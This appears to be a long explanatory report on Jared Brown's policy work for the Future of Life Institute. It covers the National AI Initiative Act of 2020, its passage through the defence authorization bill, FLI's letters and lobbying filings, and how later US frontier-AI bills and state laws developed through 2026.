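# Jared Brown's work with Congress on AI legislation at the Future of Life Institute

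## Brown's role and how an advocacy group reaches Congress

Jared Brown, a public-policy specialist, handled US government relations for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. He came to the job from Congress's research staff and held it while Congress was writing the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, its first broad law on civilian AI research.

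The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and several others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. Its mission, as stated in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), includes reducing "large-scale harm and existential risk". Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. FLI first became known for bringing people together. *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?* (Tsalidis and Klein, 2024), a policy brief from FLI's US team, points to a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico and to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, an early set of guidelines for developing the technology.

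FLI is now rich, but it was small when Brown was working on the 2020 Act. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* cites tax figures showing that the institute spent a total of $468,809 in 2020. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, and its revenue that year was about $549.5 million.

### From emergency management to AI policy

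Brown earned a degree in social psychology at the University of California, San Diego, and a master's in public policy at Georgetown. He then worked on homeland security at the US Department of Transportation, and later as an analyst of emergency management and homeland security at the Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan office inside the Library of Congress. Its analysts write reports and answer questions for members of Congress and their staff, but don't campaign for bills. Brown had therefore spent years providing information to congressional offices before he began making requests of them.

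Brown next took advisory posts at two organisations. In *GCRI Welcomes Special Advisor Jared Brown*, Seth Baum announced him as Special Advisor for Government Affairs at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation as a whole, and mentioned that he was also Senior Advisor for Government Affairs at FLI. Baum, who runs GCRI, wanted help with outreach to the federal government and valued Brown's "very practical knowledge" of how it works. The announcement is undated, but it refers to GCRI's plans for 2018–2019 and says Brown had worked at the Research Service "until recently", which suggests he moved around 2019. He held both posts by 18 February 2020, when FLI released a long podcast interview with him, *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy*.

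At some later point he became FLI's Director of U.S. and International Policy. That title comes from *Jared Brown*, a short biography on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS had put him on its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security. The biography also lists him as president of the Action Fund on Emerging Technology and Risk. It describes his work in both roles as "active advocacy" with American and foreign policymakers, plus formal advice on draft and official policy.

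The biography is undated and in the present tense, and it is probably out of date. In the summer of 2022 FLI was recruiting a Director of US Policy because a member of the team, whom the hiring notice did not name, was about to leave. Landon Klein, a former consultant to a California State Assembly committee, later held the post, according to Future of Life Institute's *Landon Klein*. Brown seems the most likely person to have been leaving, since his title covered the same work, but the public record gives no date for his departure and does not connect him with the notice. Jason Van Beek, a former general counsel to the Senate majority leader John Thune, now heads FLI's government affairs work, according to Future of Life Institute's *Jason Van Beek*.

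### The defence bill as a vehicle

Most bills in Congress never reach a final vote, because committees have more bills than they can consider and party leaders have little floor time to spare. The main exception is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets policy for the Defense Department. The fiscal year 2021 bill would be the 60th consecutive annual NDAA if it passed, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' *Defense Policy Update* (2020). Because members expect the NDAA to pass, they try to attach other measures to it, including some that have little to do with defence.

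The AI law of 2020 began as H.R. 6216, a free-standing bill from the House Science Committee. The House and Senate armed services committees each draft a version of the NDAA every year, and in 2020 the Senate committee approved its version in June. By July the House version contained the text of H.R. 6216, according to the Computing Research Association's *Update on AI Bills in Congress* (2020). The association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, called this "a major win". It also traced much of the bill to a research roadmap from the computing research community, so FLI was one of several groups with a stake in the text.

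At that stage the Senate's version had no equivalent language, and the measure could still have failed. When the two chambers pass different versions, negotiators from both settle on a single text, called a conference agreement. They can keep, rewrite or drop a provision that only one chamber adopted. Each chamber then votes on the entire text, with no further amendments.

The AI provisions survived as Division E of the final bill. A CNAS commentary (2020) described the division as a 63-page plan for a civilian-led initiative and mentioned the "painstaking negotiations" behind it. CSET's *Legislative Roundup End of Year Sprint Includes Major AI Proposals* reported that the House approved the agreement on 8 December 2020 with 335 votes in favour. President Trump vetoed the bill over matters unrelated to AI, but the Senate completed the override on 1 January 2021 by 81 votes to 13, according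 to the roll calls in LegiScan's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*.

The NDAA appeals to advocates mainly because it can become law over a presidential veto in the last week of a Congress, which a free-standing bill on AI research probably could not. In *10 AI Legislative Successes Congress Had In 2020*, Omaar listed ten AI measures that passed that year. Eight of them were in the NDAA, though the list is one analyst's selection.

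The drawback of this vehicle is that committee leaders and their aides do much of the bargaining over a conference agreement in private, late in the year, on a bill thousands of pages long. A public hearing is of little use to an outside group at that point. The group needs to know the few staff members writing the text, and they need a reason to talk to it.

Getting a provision into the NDAA does not guarantee money for it. An authorization creates a programme and may cap its spending, but Congress provides the funds through a separate appropriation. HFES, a society of human-factors engineers, explained to its members that the NDAA for fiscal year 2020 authorized $102.3 billion for research, development and testing, while a separate appropriations bill, signed the same day, funded the Department of Defense.

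The National AI Initiative Act authorized nearly $6.5 billion over five years. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2021 Newsletter* (2021) highlighted $390 million of that for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance but doesn't regulate. The authorization set a ceiling on spending but didn't provide the money. NIST gets its budget each year from the spending bill for Commerce, Justice and Science, and appropriators can give it less than the ceiling, or nothing for a particular task. Brown had made a related point in the February 2020 interview, saying that governments decide how much to spend on AI safety research "every single fiscal year".

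The gap between the two kinds of law was still a problem years later. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that NIST "cannot execute its new responsibilities without appropriate funding".

### Letters and spending requests

A letter of support is an easy way for a group to reach Congress. The group writes to a bill's sponsors and the leaders of the relevant committee, praising the provisions it wants to keep, and the sponsors can cite the group when colleagues ask who supports the bill. The Future of Life Institute sent one, *Support for H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, on 24 March 2020, and the committee's Democrats posted it on their website. Tegmark, the institute's president, signed the letter, but its last lines gave Brown's email address for any further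 help, a small sign that Brown handled the contact with congressional staff.

Members of Congress and outside groups also write to the appropriations subcommittees each year, before the bills are drafted, to request a given level of funding for a programme. For example, in April 2024, after Brown's documented work, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) published a letter on NIST's AI budget whose signatories included Amazon, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), GitHub and FLI. They asked congressional leaders to meet the agency's $48 million request for one research account, according to Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that backed the effort. FLI's signature probably counted for little on its own, but an appropriator would notice the breadth of the list, since Amazon and the ACLU seldom want the same thing from a technology bill.

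FLI's newsletters show the same shift from the Act to its funding. *FLI April 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) reported that the institute was supporting policymakers as they considered several bills to reform federal research funding, and presented this as a continuation of its work on the 2020 Act. *FLI November 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) said the US policy team was pressing for more funding for research on AI safety and ethics. The team was also backing candidates for the new National AI Advisory Committee, whose members the Secretary of Commerce chooses, and taking part in NIST's workshops on an AI risk framework. Neither newsletter names Brown in connection with this work.

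### What the lobbying filings show

American law allows a charity such as FLI to lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its work. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbying firms to register their clients and report four times a year on the issues they raised and the parts of government they approached.

FLI has hired several such firms. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* names Tony Samp, Nathaniel Bell and Liz Albertine as the lobbyists on the earlier of two engagements. Samp had advised Senator Martin Heinrich, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, and now heads the AI policy practice at the law firm DLA Piper. Albertine had been chief of staff to Representative Rosa DeLauro, who became chair of the House Appropriations Committee in 2021. Samp and Albertine's experience with appropriators made them good choices for FLI, which wanted money for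 NIST.

The bills in the filings fit that purpose. Five are spending bills: the Consolidated Appropriations Act for 2021, and Commerce, Justice and Science bills for fiscal years 2022, 2023 (one from each chamber) and 2024. The other three are part of the long effort to expand federal research and compete with China in technology. One of them, H.R. 4346, appears under an old title about Supreme Court security, but Congress later used that bill number to enact the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The filings record contacts with the House and the Executive Office of the President.

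The list includes neither H.R. 6216 nor the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. Judging by these filings, FLI paid outside lobbyists to work on research funding after the National AI Initiative Act was largely settled, while its own people advocated for the Act. This is consistent with FLI's January 2021 newsletter, in which the institute said it had "actively supported and advocated" for the Act throughout 2020.

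A second engagement in the ProPublica database lists Callie Fuselier, Patrick Kirby, Jordan Cooper and Matthew Cutts, and describes the subject only as advocacy on "artificial intelligence policy issues". ProPublica shows no fees for either engagement. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, a second-hand compilation of filings, puts FLI's payments to the law firm Dentons, where Fuselier and Cutts work on the account, at about $450,000 through March 2026. That figure excludes any payments to Samp and his colleagues or to the newest firm, BG Advocacy of Santa Barbara, which has had FLI as a client since 18 February 2026, according to the U.S. Senate lobbying register.

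None of these records lists Brown as a lobbyist, but the filings cover outside firms, so an employee who talks to Congress for his own organisation would not appear in them. In-house staff count as lobbyists under the Disclosure Act only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that employer on lobbying over a three-month period. Brown could have spoken to congressional offices regularly without meeting that threshold.

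### Briefing members and their staff

A briefing is usually a private meeting or small seminar in which an outside specialist explains a subject to the people who draft bills. Most congressional aides cover many topics and can't study any of them for long, so they tend to go back to specialists who are clear and don't oversell. Briefings leave far less of a record than letters or lobbying reports. FLI's January 2021 newsletter mentions "formal and informal advice on AI risk management" to the US government during 2020, without saying who gave it or to which offices.

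No briefing of congressional staff by Brown, with a date, an audience and a subject, is on the public record.

The documented ones came later and involved his colleagues. On 24 October 2023 Tegmark was one of 23 experts at the second AI Insight Forum, one of a series of closed sessions for senators and their staff. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised the series with three other senators, including Heinrich, Samp's former employer. Tegmark's written statement is on Schumer's Senate website. According to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, Tegmark tried to raise superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) during the session, and another speaker recommended leaving the subject alone. Tegmark told the newspaper that Congress should set up a new agency for AI safety standards and make companies prove that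 their products are safe.

Members of FLI's team had also briefed the House task force on AI by November 2024, according to Tsalidis and Klein, who don't say who spoke or what about. For the most recent briefing, on 16 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for Tegmark, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra to address senators of both parties in private for an hour, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

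## The argument for shaping AI law early

Brown made his fullest public case for working on AI policy in a Future of Life Institute podcast released on 18 February 2020, five weeks before the institute wrote to Congress about H.R. 6216. The host, Lucas Perry, interviewed him and Nicolas Moës, an economist who represented another nonprofit, The Future Society, in Brussels. Perry asked whether current AI policy matters to someone whose main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people or better.

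Brown and Moës both argued that people worried about AGI should help write the first AI laws. In their view, governments were turning loose principles about AI into binding law. Once a government had passed its first broad law, they thought, it would leave the subject alone for years and then keep most of that law when it revised it. They therefore wanted the safety provisions worded so that they would still work for far more powerful systems. Brown said more about the timing, and Moës said more about who would take part in writing the laws.

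### From principles to binding law

Brown counted at least 80 sets of AI principles issued by governments, companies and other groups by early 2020. He considered those of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, the most important because so many states had signed them, including the United States. Such principles are soft law, meaning nobody has to follow them, but Brown thought the move towards hard law, or binding statutes and regulations, had begun. The White House had published draft principles for regulatory agencies, and individual departments were already dealing with algorithms in housing, diagnostic software and autonomous vehicles. No law yet covered AI across all sectors, but he believed both the US and the EU were developing one.

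Moës expected European legislation within the European Commission's five-year term, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The American half of the prediction has been less accurate. Congress passed a cross-sector law within a year of the interview, but it binds federal agencies, not AI companies. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) lists activities including research grants, school programmes and coordination between departments. Binding American rules for developers of the most capable models came from the states.

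### How soon legislators come back

Brown argued that governments typically turn to an issue only "once every five, maybe even 10 years". Someone who arrived three years later with a brilliant idea would probably find that the government had enacted its "formative legislation on AI" a year or two before. Moës agreed that lawmakers would be very unlikely to reopen a policy, provided it benefited most people. He also thought the players in Brussels were already in place and bargaining with each other, with little interest in outside views. Brown made a slightly weaker claim about Washington, comparing it to a chess game in which many of the pawns were on the board and industry was the queen.

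Congress's attention returned to AI less than three years after the National AI Initiative Act became law in January 2021. By autumn 2023, senators were holding their AI Insight Forums, with Tegmark among the guests. By Brown's reckoning, Congress should have been inactive on AI in early 2023, three years after the interview, because the Act had already passed.

Passing a law has been much slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Neither party had united behind a plan, and Senate Majority Whip John Barrasso told reporters that he didn't see a solution ready for a vote (Roll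 Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, that had been proposed by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

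So a person who first brought Congress an idea about frontier AI in 2023, or even in 2026, wasn't too late, at least in the sense Brown warned about. His interval might still prove about right for enactment, since 2027 would be six years after the first Act became law, and Congress could pass one of these bills then. But he was probably wrong to assume that the first broad law would also be the formative one, because the 2020 Act dealt with research and coordination and left the rules for developers open.

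His estimate also didn't account for shocks. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse linked the new proposals to cyber incidents that had raised fears of developers losing control of their models. Advocates can prepare draft legislation before such incidents, even though they can't control when they happen.

### Why early wording might last

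Path dependency is the tendency of early decisions to limit or steer later ones. Moës said the first legislation would probably "shape the box in which future legislation can evolve", because people who draft laws copy from older ones. He had seen provisions on fairness, deception and fundamental rights "almost copy pasted" into later texts. If a law already mentioned robustness (reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions), corrigibility (letting people correct or shut down a system) and the alignment of a system's values, drafters might copy that passage 10 or 15 years later, even if its original supporters had lost all influence.

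Brown argued mainly from legislators' reluctance to make fundamental reforms. He said that safety provisions in the first laws were "unlikely to be removed in future legislation". He compared the stakes with the American decision to use nuclear weapons in 1945, which changed all later nuclear policy in ways that nobody can now disentangle. AI policy, he thought, would have equally important junctures, and people not involved in the decisions might not recognise them. His example was autonomous weapons, which governments might ban or might come to use indiscriminately. The National AI Initiative Act was a research bill, very different from a decision about such weapons, and the comparison gives little reason to think that the Act was a juncture of this kind.

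Old wording is useful only if it still fits the technology. Brown and Moës called policy that continues to fit "evergreen", which Brown defined as "long lasting and adaptive". He contrasted it with technology laws written for the problems of their day, which soon become outdated or even harmful. Neither guest offered a sample clause. Drafting is the hard part, because a clause broad enough to cover the AI of 2035 may be too vague to impose any obligation in 2021.

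Events in January 2025 partly tested the argument about statutes. On his first day back in office, President Trump repealed President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe AI, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance".

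The National AI Initiative Act survived, and PolicyRisk's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* shows the office it created still in the US Code in April 2026. Trump's order took its definition of AI from the Act. That definition, in U.S. Congress' *National AI Initiative Act*, covers systems that perceive real or virtual environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action. Moës predicted this kind of copying, although the order borrowed a definition rather than a safety rule.

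The comparison gives Brown only modest support. A president can revoke an executive order alone, while repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers and usually the president's agreement. Nobody had much reason to attack the Act either, since it mostly funds research and coordinates agencies. A clause that cost companies money would be a much better test of whether safety language stays in law. The U.S. Code also ends the Initiative ten years after 1 January 2021, so it will lapse if Congress does nothing, even if legislators are reluctant to remove existing provisions.

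The choice of agency may have lasted longer than the wording. The three bills of December 2026 would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which contains NIST, the agency Congress asked in 2020 to work on AI risk. A separate bill backed by Representative Whitesides would have NIST track how far AI systems can develop their successors, but other members would use other departments. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown, according to Roll Call.

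### Budgets, liability and tolerance for risk

Brown asked listeners of the Future of Life Institute podcast to picture the world in which AGI arrives, on whatever timeline they found likely. Some worlds would cope better than others, and one in the middle of a third world war, for example, would cope badly. He argued that ordinary policy decisions make some of these worlds more likely than others. His clearest example was the yearly choice between spending on AI safety and spending on capability.

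That example fits poorly with his warning about closing windows of opportunity. An advocate who fails to win safety funding can try again in the next budget, and one who succeeds has to defend the money again, so advocating every year matters more for appropriations than starting early.

Brown thought liability, the question of who is legally responsible when something goes wrong, was among the most important near-term decisions for safety. If an autonomous vehicle hits a school bus, or an algorithm systematically violates a minority group's civil rights, the law might hold the developer responsible, or the organisation using the system, or nobody. Whoever has to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. Brown advised governments against using "blanket liability" to encourage AI adoption. He evidently meant blanket protection from liability, because he worried that people would then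 defer to the systems unquestioningly instead of using their own judgement.

Moës mentioned that an EU expert group had already recommended changes to product liability rules, which legislators could translate directly into law. The American proposal closest to Brown's concern, the SAFE AI Act, came almost seven years later. Hashim and colleagues write that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

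Brown also drew on his background in emergency management. The US builds much of its flood protection to withstand a storm with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, while other countries have chosen very different standards. He said governments would have to make a similar choice about AI, and that the EU has traditionally been more willing than the US to restrict a technology until it understands the risks. Moës was sceptical of the comparison. Engineers can quantify the force of a flood quite easily, but the effects of AI are much harder to predict because they depend on how people respond to it.

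### Races and military dialogue

Brown said that in a race, two states or companies that see a huge advantage in being first will tend to cut corners on safety. Perry asked whether racing for more capable AI wasn't simply the rational thing to do, and Brown answered that it depends on how much risk each side sees. Cutting corners improves a competitor's chance of winning but raises the chance of an accident that hurts everyone. It looks sensible to a competitor that thinks the risk of an accident is near zero, but if both sides come to believe that a careless winner could ruin them both, each has a reason to slow down. Brown therefore wanted to give both governments better information about the dangers.

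Moës thought rivals could share safety techniques, because these benefit everyone, but that states would race for raw capability. His solution was an institution that both sides accept as legitimate and that can enforce a deal between them. He admitted that building one would demand a lot but thought it was worth it.

Brown cited as precedents the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met during the Cold War, and the treaty banning biological weapons. He also cited a provision in the latest defence authorization act on the importance of dialogue between militaries, potentially even with North Korea and Iran. He seems to have meant section 1675 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019), which gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to report on military talks that reduce the risk of a miscalculation leading to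 nuclear war. The negotiators' notes, in U.S. Congress' *Report on Nuclear Forces of the United States and Near-Peer Countries* (2019), name Russia, China, Iran and North Korea and describe a Senate amendment that extended the Secretary's report to contacts between nongovernmental organisations and their foreign counterparts.

Brown's summary was a little generous. Congress asked for a report on such dialogues but didn't set any up, and the subject was nuclear war. He reasonably offered such dialogue as a model for handling new technologies, but it is fragile. China cut off direct military dialogue with the US in 2022, according to the journal The Watch, which also reported that the American defence chief, Pete Hegseth, and China's Admiral Dong later agreed to set up new channels.

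The idea of a race still strongly influences Washington. In September 2026 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected any moratorium on AI development on the grounds that the US would lose its edge to China, Roll Call reported. But some of the competitors had begun to make a version of Brown's argument. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Representative Whitesides. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting federal officials limit how fast a company's models become more capable. It remains unclear whether China would accept similar limits, which was the problem Moës's institution was supposed to solve.

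### Brussels, Sacramento and federal preemption

Moës brought up the "Brussels effect", in which companies around the world adapt to EU law to keep access to the European market, and foreign legislators copy the text. The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Brown proposed adding Sacramento, California's capital, because the state had copied much of that regulation into its own privacy act and would be the world's sixth or seventh largest economy if it were a country. He wasn't sure the pattern would last, because other governments might try to legislate first.

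California has had a good deal of influence on AI law. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft's definitions with those in the two state laws and found a few notable differences. For instance, the draft covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, while the states used revenue only to identify "large" developers. The draft also dropped the states' requirement that a catastrophic harm arise from a "single incident".

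The bill that followed in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), used that phrase. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California's law has the same thresholds. This is the path dependency that Moës described, but here a state law influenced a federal bill.

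Federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state law, has become the main threat to the Sacramento effect, and Brown didn't discuss it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban after 260 state legislators, 40 state attorneys general and more than 140 organisations objected, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025). FLI had campaigned against the ban and released a video advertisement about it.

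Proposals to preempt state AI laws kept coming back. Congressional leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the defence authorization act in November 2025, according to the FLI statement *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations* (Jones, 2026). The National AI Initiative Act had passed as part of an earlier defence authorization act, and a measure FLI opposed could just as easily have passed the same way. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate. The June draft included a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, ArcaMax reported, and so did the original FRONTIER Act. By December none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, a change Hashim and colleagues called remarkable.

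Brown pointed out that states license drivers, doctors and lawyers, so when AI takes over work that a licensed person used to do, governments have to decide again which level of government is responsible. He listed this as an open question and didn't say which level he favoured.

### Present harms and distant ones

The most common objection to Brown's work is that attention to distant risks distracts from harms that AI is already causing. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Fortune by Lazzaro, 2023). Critics told Politico they feared that this network's focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies. The story focused on Open Philanthropy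 rather than Brown, but the same objection applies to anyone who asks busy congressional staff to think about human extinction.

The two guests on the Future of Life Institute podcast had answered this objection three years earlier. Moës said that because AI is a general-purpose technology, even short-term policy has long-term effects on all of society. A rule on robustness or liability can protect people from faulty products now and from more dangerous systems later. Brown's examples also included near-term harms, such as a biased algorithm in his discussion of liability. In a question to the journalist Ezra Klein, transcribed on Podchaser, a podcast listener similarly argued that people who worry about different harms from the same source are usually political allies, because one policy can often address both.

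Moës said it was too early to raise AGI in policy meetings in Brussels, and that people who talked about nothing else might seem irrelevant and lose the chance to gain experience. Advisers on current problems, he said, would meanwhile build up 10 or 20 years of authority. A critic could fairly object that this treats work on present harms partly as a way to gain access to policymakers. Brown was less explicit about access, but he too said that people with long-term concerns had to engage with short-term policymaking so that the resulting policies would remain relevant over time.

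Later events partly support each side. The proposed ban on state laws threatened both kinds of rules, and put FLI on the same side as groups working on child safety and consumer protection. Congress has also dealt with more than one AI problem at a time. In December 2025 it advanced measures on AI in defence and on children's safety online, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On the other hand, the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage would exclude the biased algorithm that Brown worried about. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the act as one part of a broader framework, but the sponsors introduced the part about catastrophic risk as a separate bill.

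## What the institute sought in the National AI Initiative Act

The Future of Life Institute was able to try Brown's argument on a real bill, H.R. 6216. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced it on 12 March 2020 with the committee's senior Republican, Frank Lucas, and four other members. Twelve days later the institute offered all six its "full support" in the letter that named Brown as its contact.

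FLI thanked the bill's sponsors for three provisions in particular: funding for AI safety research, a requirement that scientists applying for grants submit ethics statements, and an order for NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. It asked for no changes to the bill. Congress later kept the framework, replaced the ethics requirement with a report, and kept the safety research clause intact for only one of three agencies.

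The letter doesn't mention AGI or human extinction. FLI came closest when it quoted the White House's draft guidance on regulating AI, which warned that a system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". This fairly describes the alignment problem, and quoting it let FLI present the problem as one the government already recognised. On the podcast, Moës had thought it was too early to raise AGI in Brussels policy meetings, and FLI was similarly cautious in Washington.

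The table compares the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), with Division E of the defence act as the U.S. Congress enacted it.

| What FLI praised | H.R. 6216, March 2020 | Division E, January 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research at NIST | Sec. 301(a)(1)(D): the director "shall" support it | Sec. 5301: the director "may" support it | Weakened |
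| Safety research at the National Science Foundation | Sec. 401(c)(1)(F): "safety and robustness" on a list of grant topics | Sec. 5401(b)(1): no list, only "trustworthy" AI | Dropped as a named topic |
| Safety research at the Department of Energy | Sec. 501(b)(7): the secretary "shall" fund topics including "safety and robustness" | Sec. 5501(b)(7): the same words | Survived |
| Ethics statements | Secs. 401(c)(3)(B) and 501(e)(1): "a requirement for an ethics statement" | Secs. 5401(d)(2) and 5501(e): a report on "options for requiring" one | Dropped as a requirement |
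| NIST risk framework | Sec. 301(b): voluntary, due in two years | Sec. 5301: voluntary, due in two years | Survived, with changes |

### Safety research at three agencies

FLI pointed to the phrase "assurance, verification, validation, security, and control", which appears, with small variations, in all three agencies' sections. To engineers, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification is what people need. Control refers to people's ability to keep directing the system. FLI had run two rounds of privately funded grants for AI safety research, and it told the sponsors that federal money could improve safety as well as "the raw capabilities of AI systems".

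Congress kept the NIST clause's description of safety research word for word but made the research optional by changing "shall" to "may". A NIST director short of money could therefore lawfully do none of it. Congress partly made up for this with a new mission clause, which says NIST "shall" support standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy AI.

The loss at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, was probably more important, because the NSF was due to receive about three quarters of the Act's money. But the original bill listed safety only among the areas that the NSF's research "may include", so FLI lost a signal to the people who design grant programmes rather than guaranteed funding. The deleted list also included "forecasting of future capabilities, applications, and impacts", which would obviously interest anyone worried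 about AGI, though FLI hadn't mentioned it in the letter.

The Department of Energy got the strongest wording. But its programme covers AI for the department's own mission, such as large simulations and new computer hardware. Trustworthy AI is the last of its seven topics, and the secretary could comply with the clause by funding a modest amount of safety work.

### Ethics statements

The ethics requirement would have given the NSF and the Department of Energy 18 months from the Act to rewrite their instructions for funding applicants so that proposals included an ethics statement. Officials would have considered the statement during review, together with any comments from outside scientists, and could have let it affect the award. A statement might cover the benefits of the research, "any foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society", and ways to reduce those risks. The agencies would also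 have had to explain what counted as such a risk.

FLI called these requirements "sensible" and said they would make researchers think about risks before anyone came to harm. The obligation was light, since the bill set no standard that a project had to meet and a careful applicant could probably have written an acceptable statement without changing the research.

Congress still removed it, and under Division E the two agencies only have to report on options for requiring an ethics or risk statement. The reports are due six months after the National Academies of Sciences publish a study of how to govern computing research, but the Act sets no deadline for that study. The Energy Department's report covers only research at its national laboratories and user facilities.

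Congress did keep the sentence FLI had quoted in support of the requirement. It says that including ethical and safety considerations in grant reviews "may help mitigate potential harms before they happen". Congress labelled this a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force.

Neither text explains the change. The drafting may have contributed, because the original clause applied to "any proposal for funding". FLI took this to mean proposals for AI research, which was a natural reading given the clause's placement, but a cautious agency could have read it as covering every grant it made. Universities and agencies also had reason to dislike more paperwork. No document shows that either objection was decisive.

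### The risk framework

FLI was "especially grateful" for NIST's AI risk management framework, the provision on which it got the most of what it wanted. Congress kept the two-year deadline and the instruction to "periodically update" the framework, which is about as close as the Act comes to what Brown called evergreen policy. NIST published the first version in January 2023.

The final wording was in one respect better for FLI than the text it had endorsed. H.R. 6216 called for methods of "mitigating risks to" AI systems, a phrase FLI quoted with approval. Read literally, it covers threats such as an attacker tampering with a model. Division E calls for methods of "mitigating risks from" AI systems, which clearly covers harm a system might do to people. Congress also added methods for developing trustworthy systems, where the bill had mentioned only assessing them. Nobody has published evidence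 of whether FLI or someone else proposed changing "to" to "from".

Congress cut the bill's requirements that NIST define "levels" of trustworthiness and provide "implementation steps", so the framework no longer had to help anyone rank one system as more trustworthy than another. Congress also removed a rule against prescribing "specific solutions", which gave NIST a little more freedom, but kept the rule against requiring particular products.

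FLI expected the framework to help researchers think through the ethics of their work even when no grant required them to, and to give federal agencies the risk assessment methods that the White House's draft guidance assumed they had. Helping researchers became more important once the ethics requirement was gone. Neither text made the framework mandatory, although both direct the Energy Department to bring its own policies on AI risk into line with it where necessary.

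### Clauses the letter left out

FLI didn't discuss the part of H.R. 6216 that contained some of the wording closest to Brown's interests. That part created a National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president on the state of the science, "including progress towards artificial general intelligence". Congress kept this almost unchanged, so AGI entered federal law in January 2021 as a subject on which the committee would give advice.

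Division E then added accountability, which was missing from the original bill, to the committee's topics. Accountability includes "the responsibility for any violations of existing laws" by an AI system, which is close to the liability question Brown had raised on the podcast. However, the committee can only make recommendations, and the clause doesn't specify who should be liable.

### Into the defence bill and past a veto

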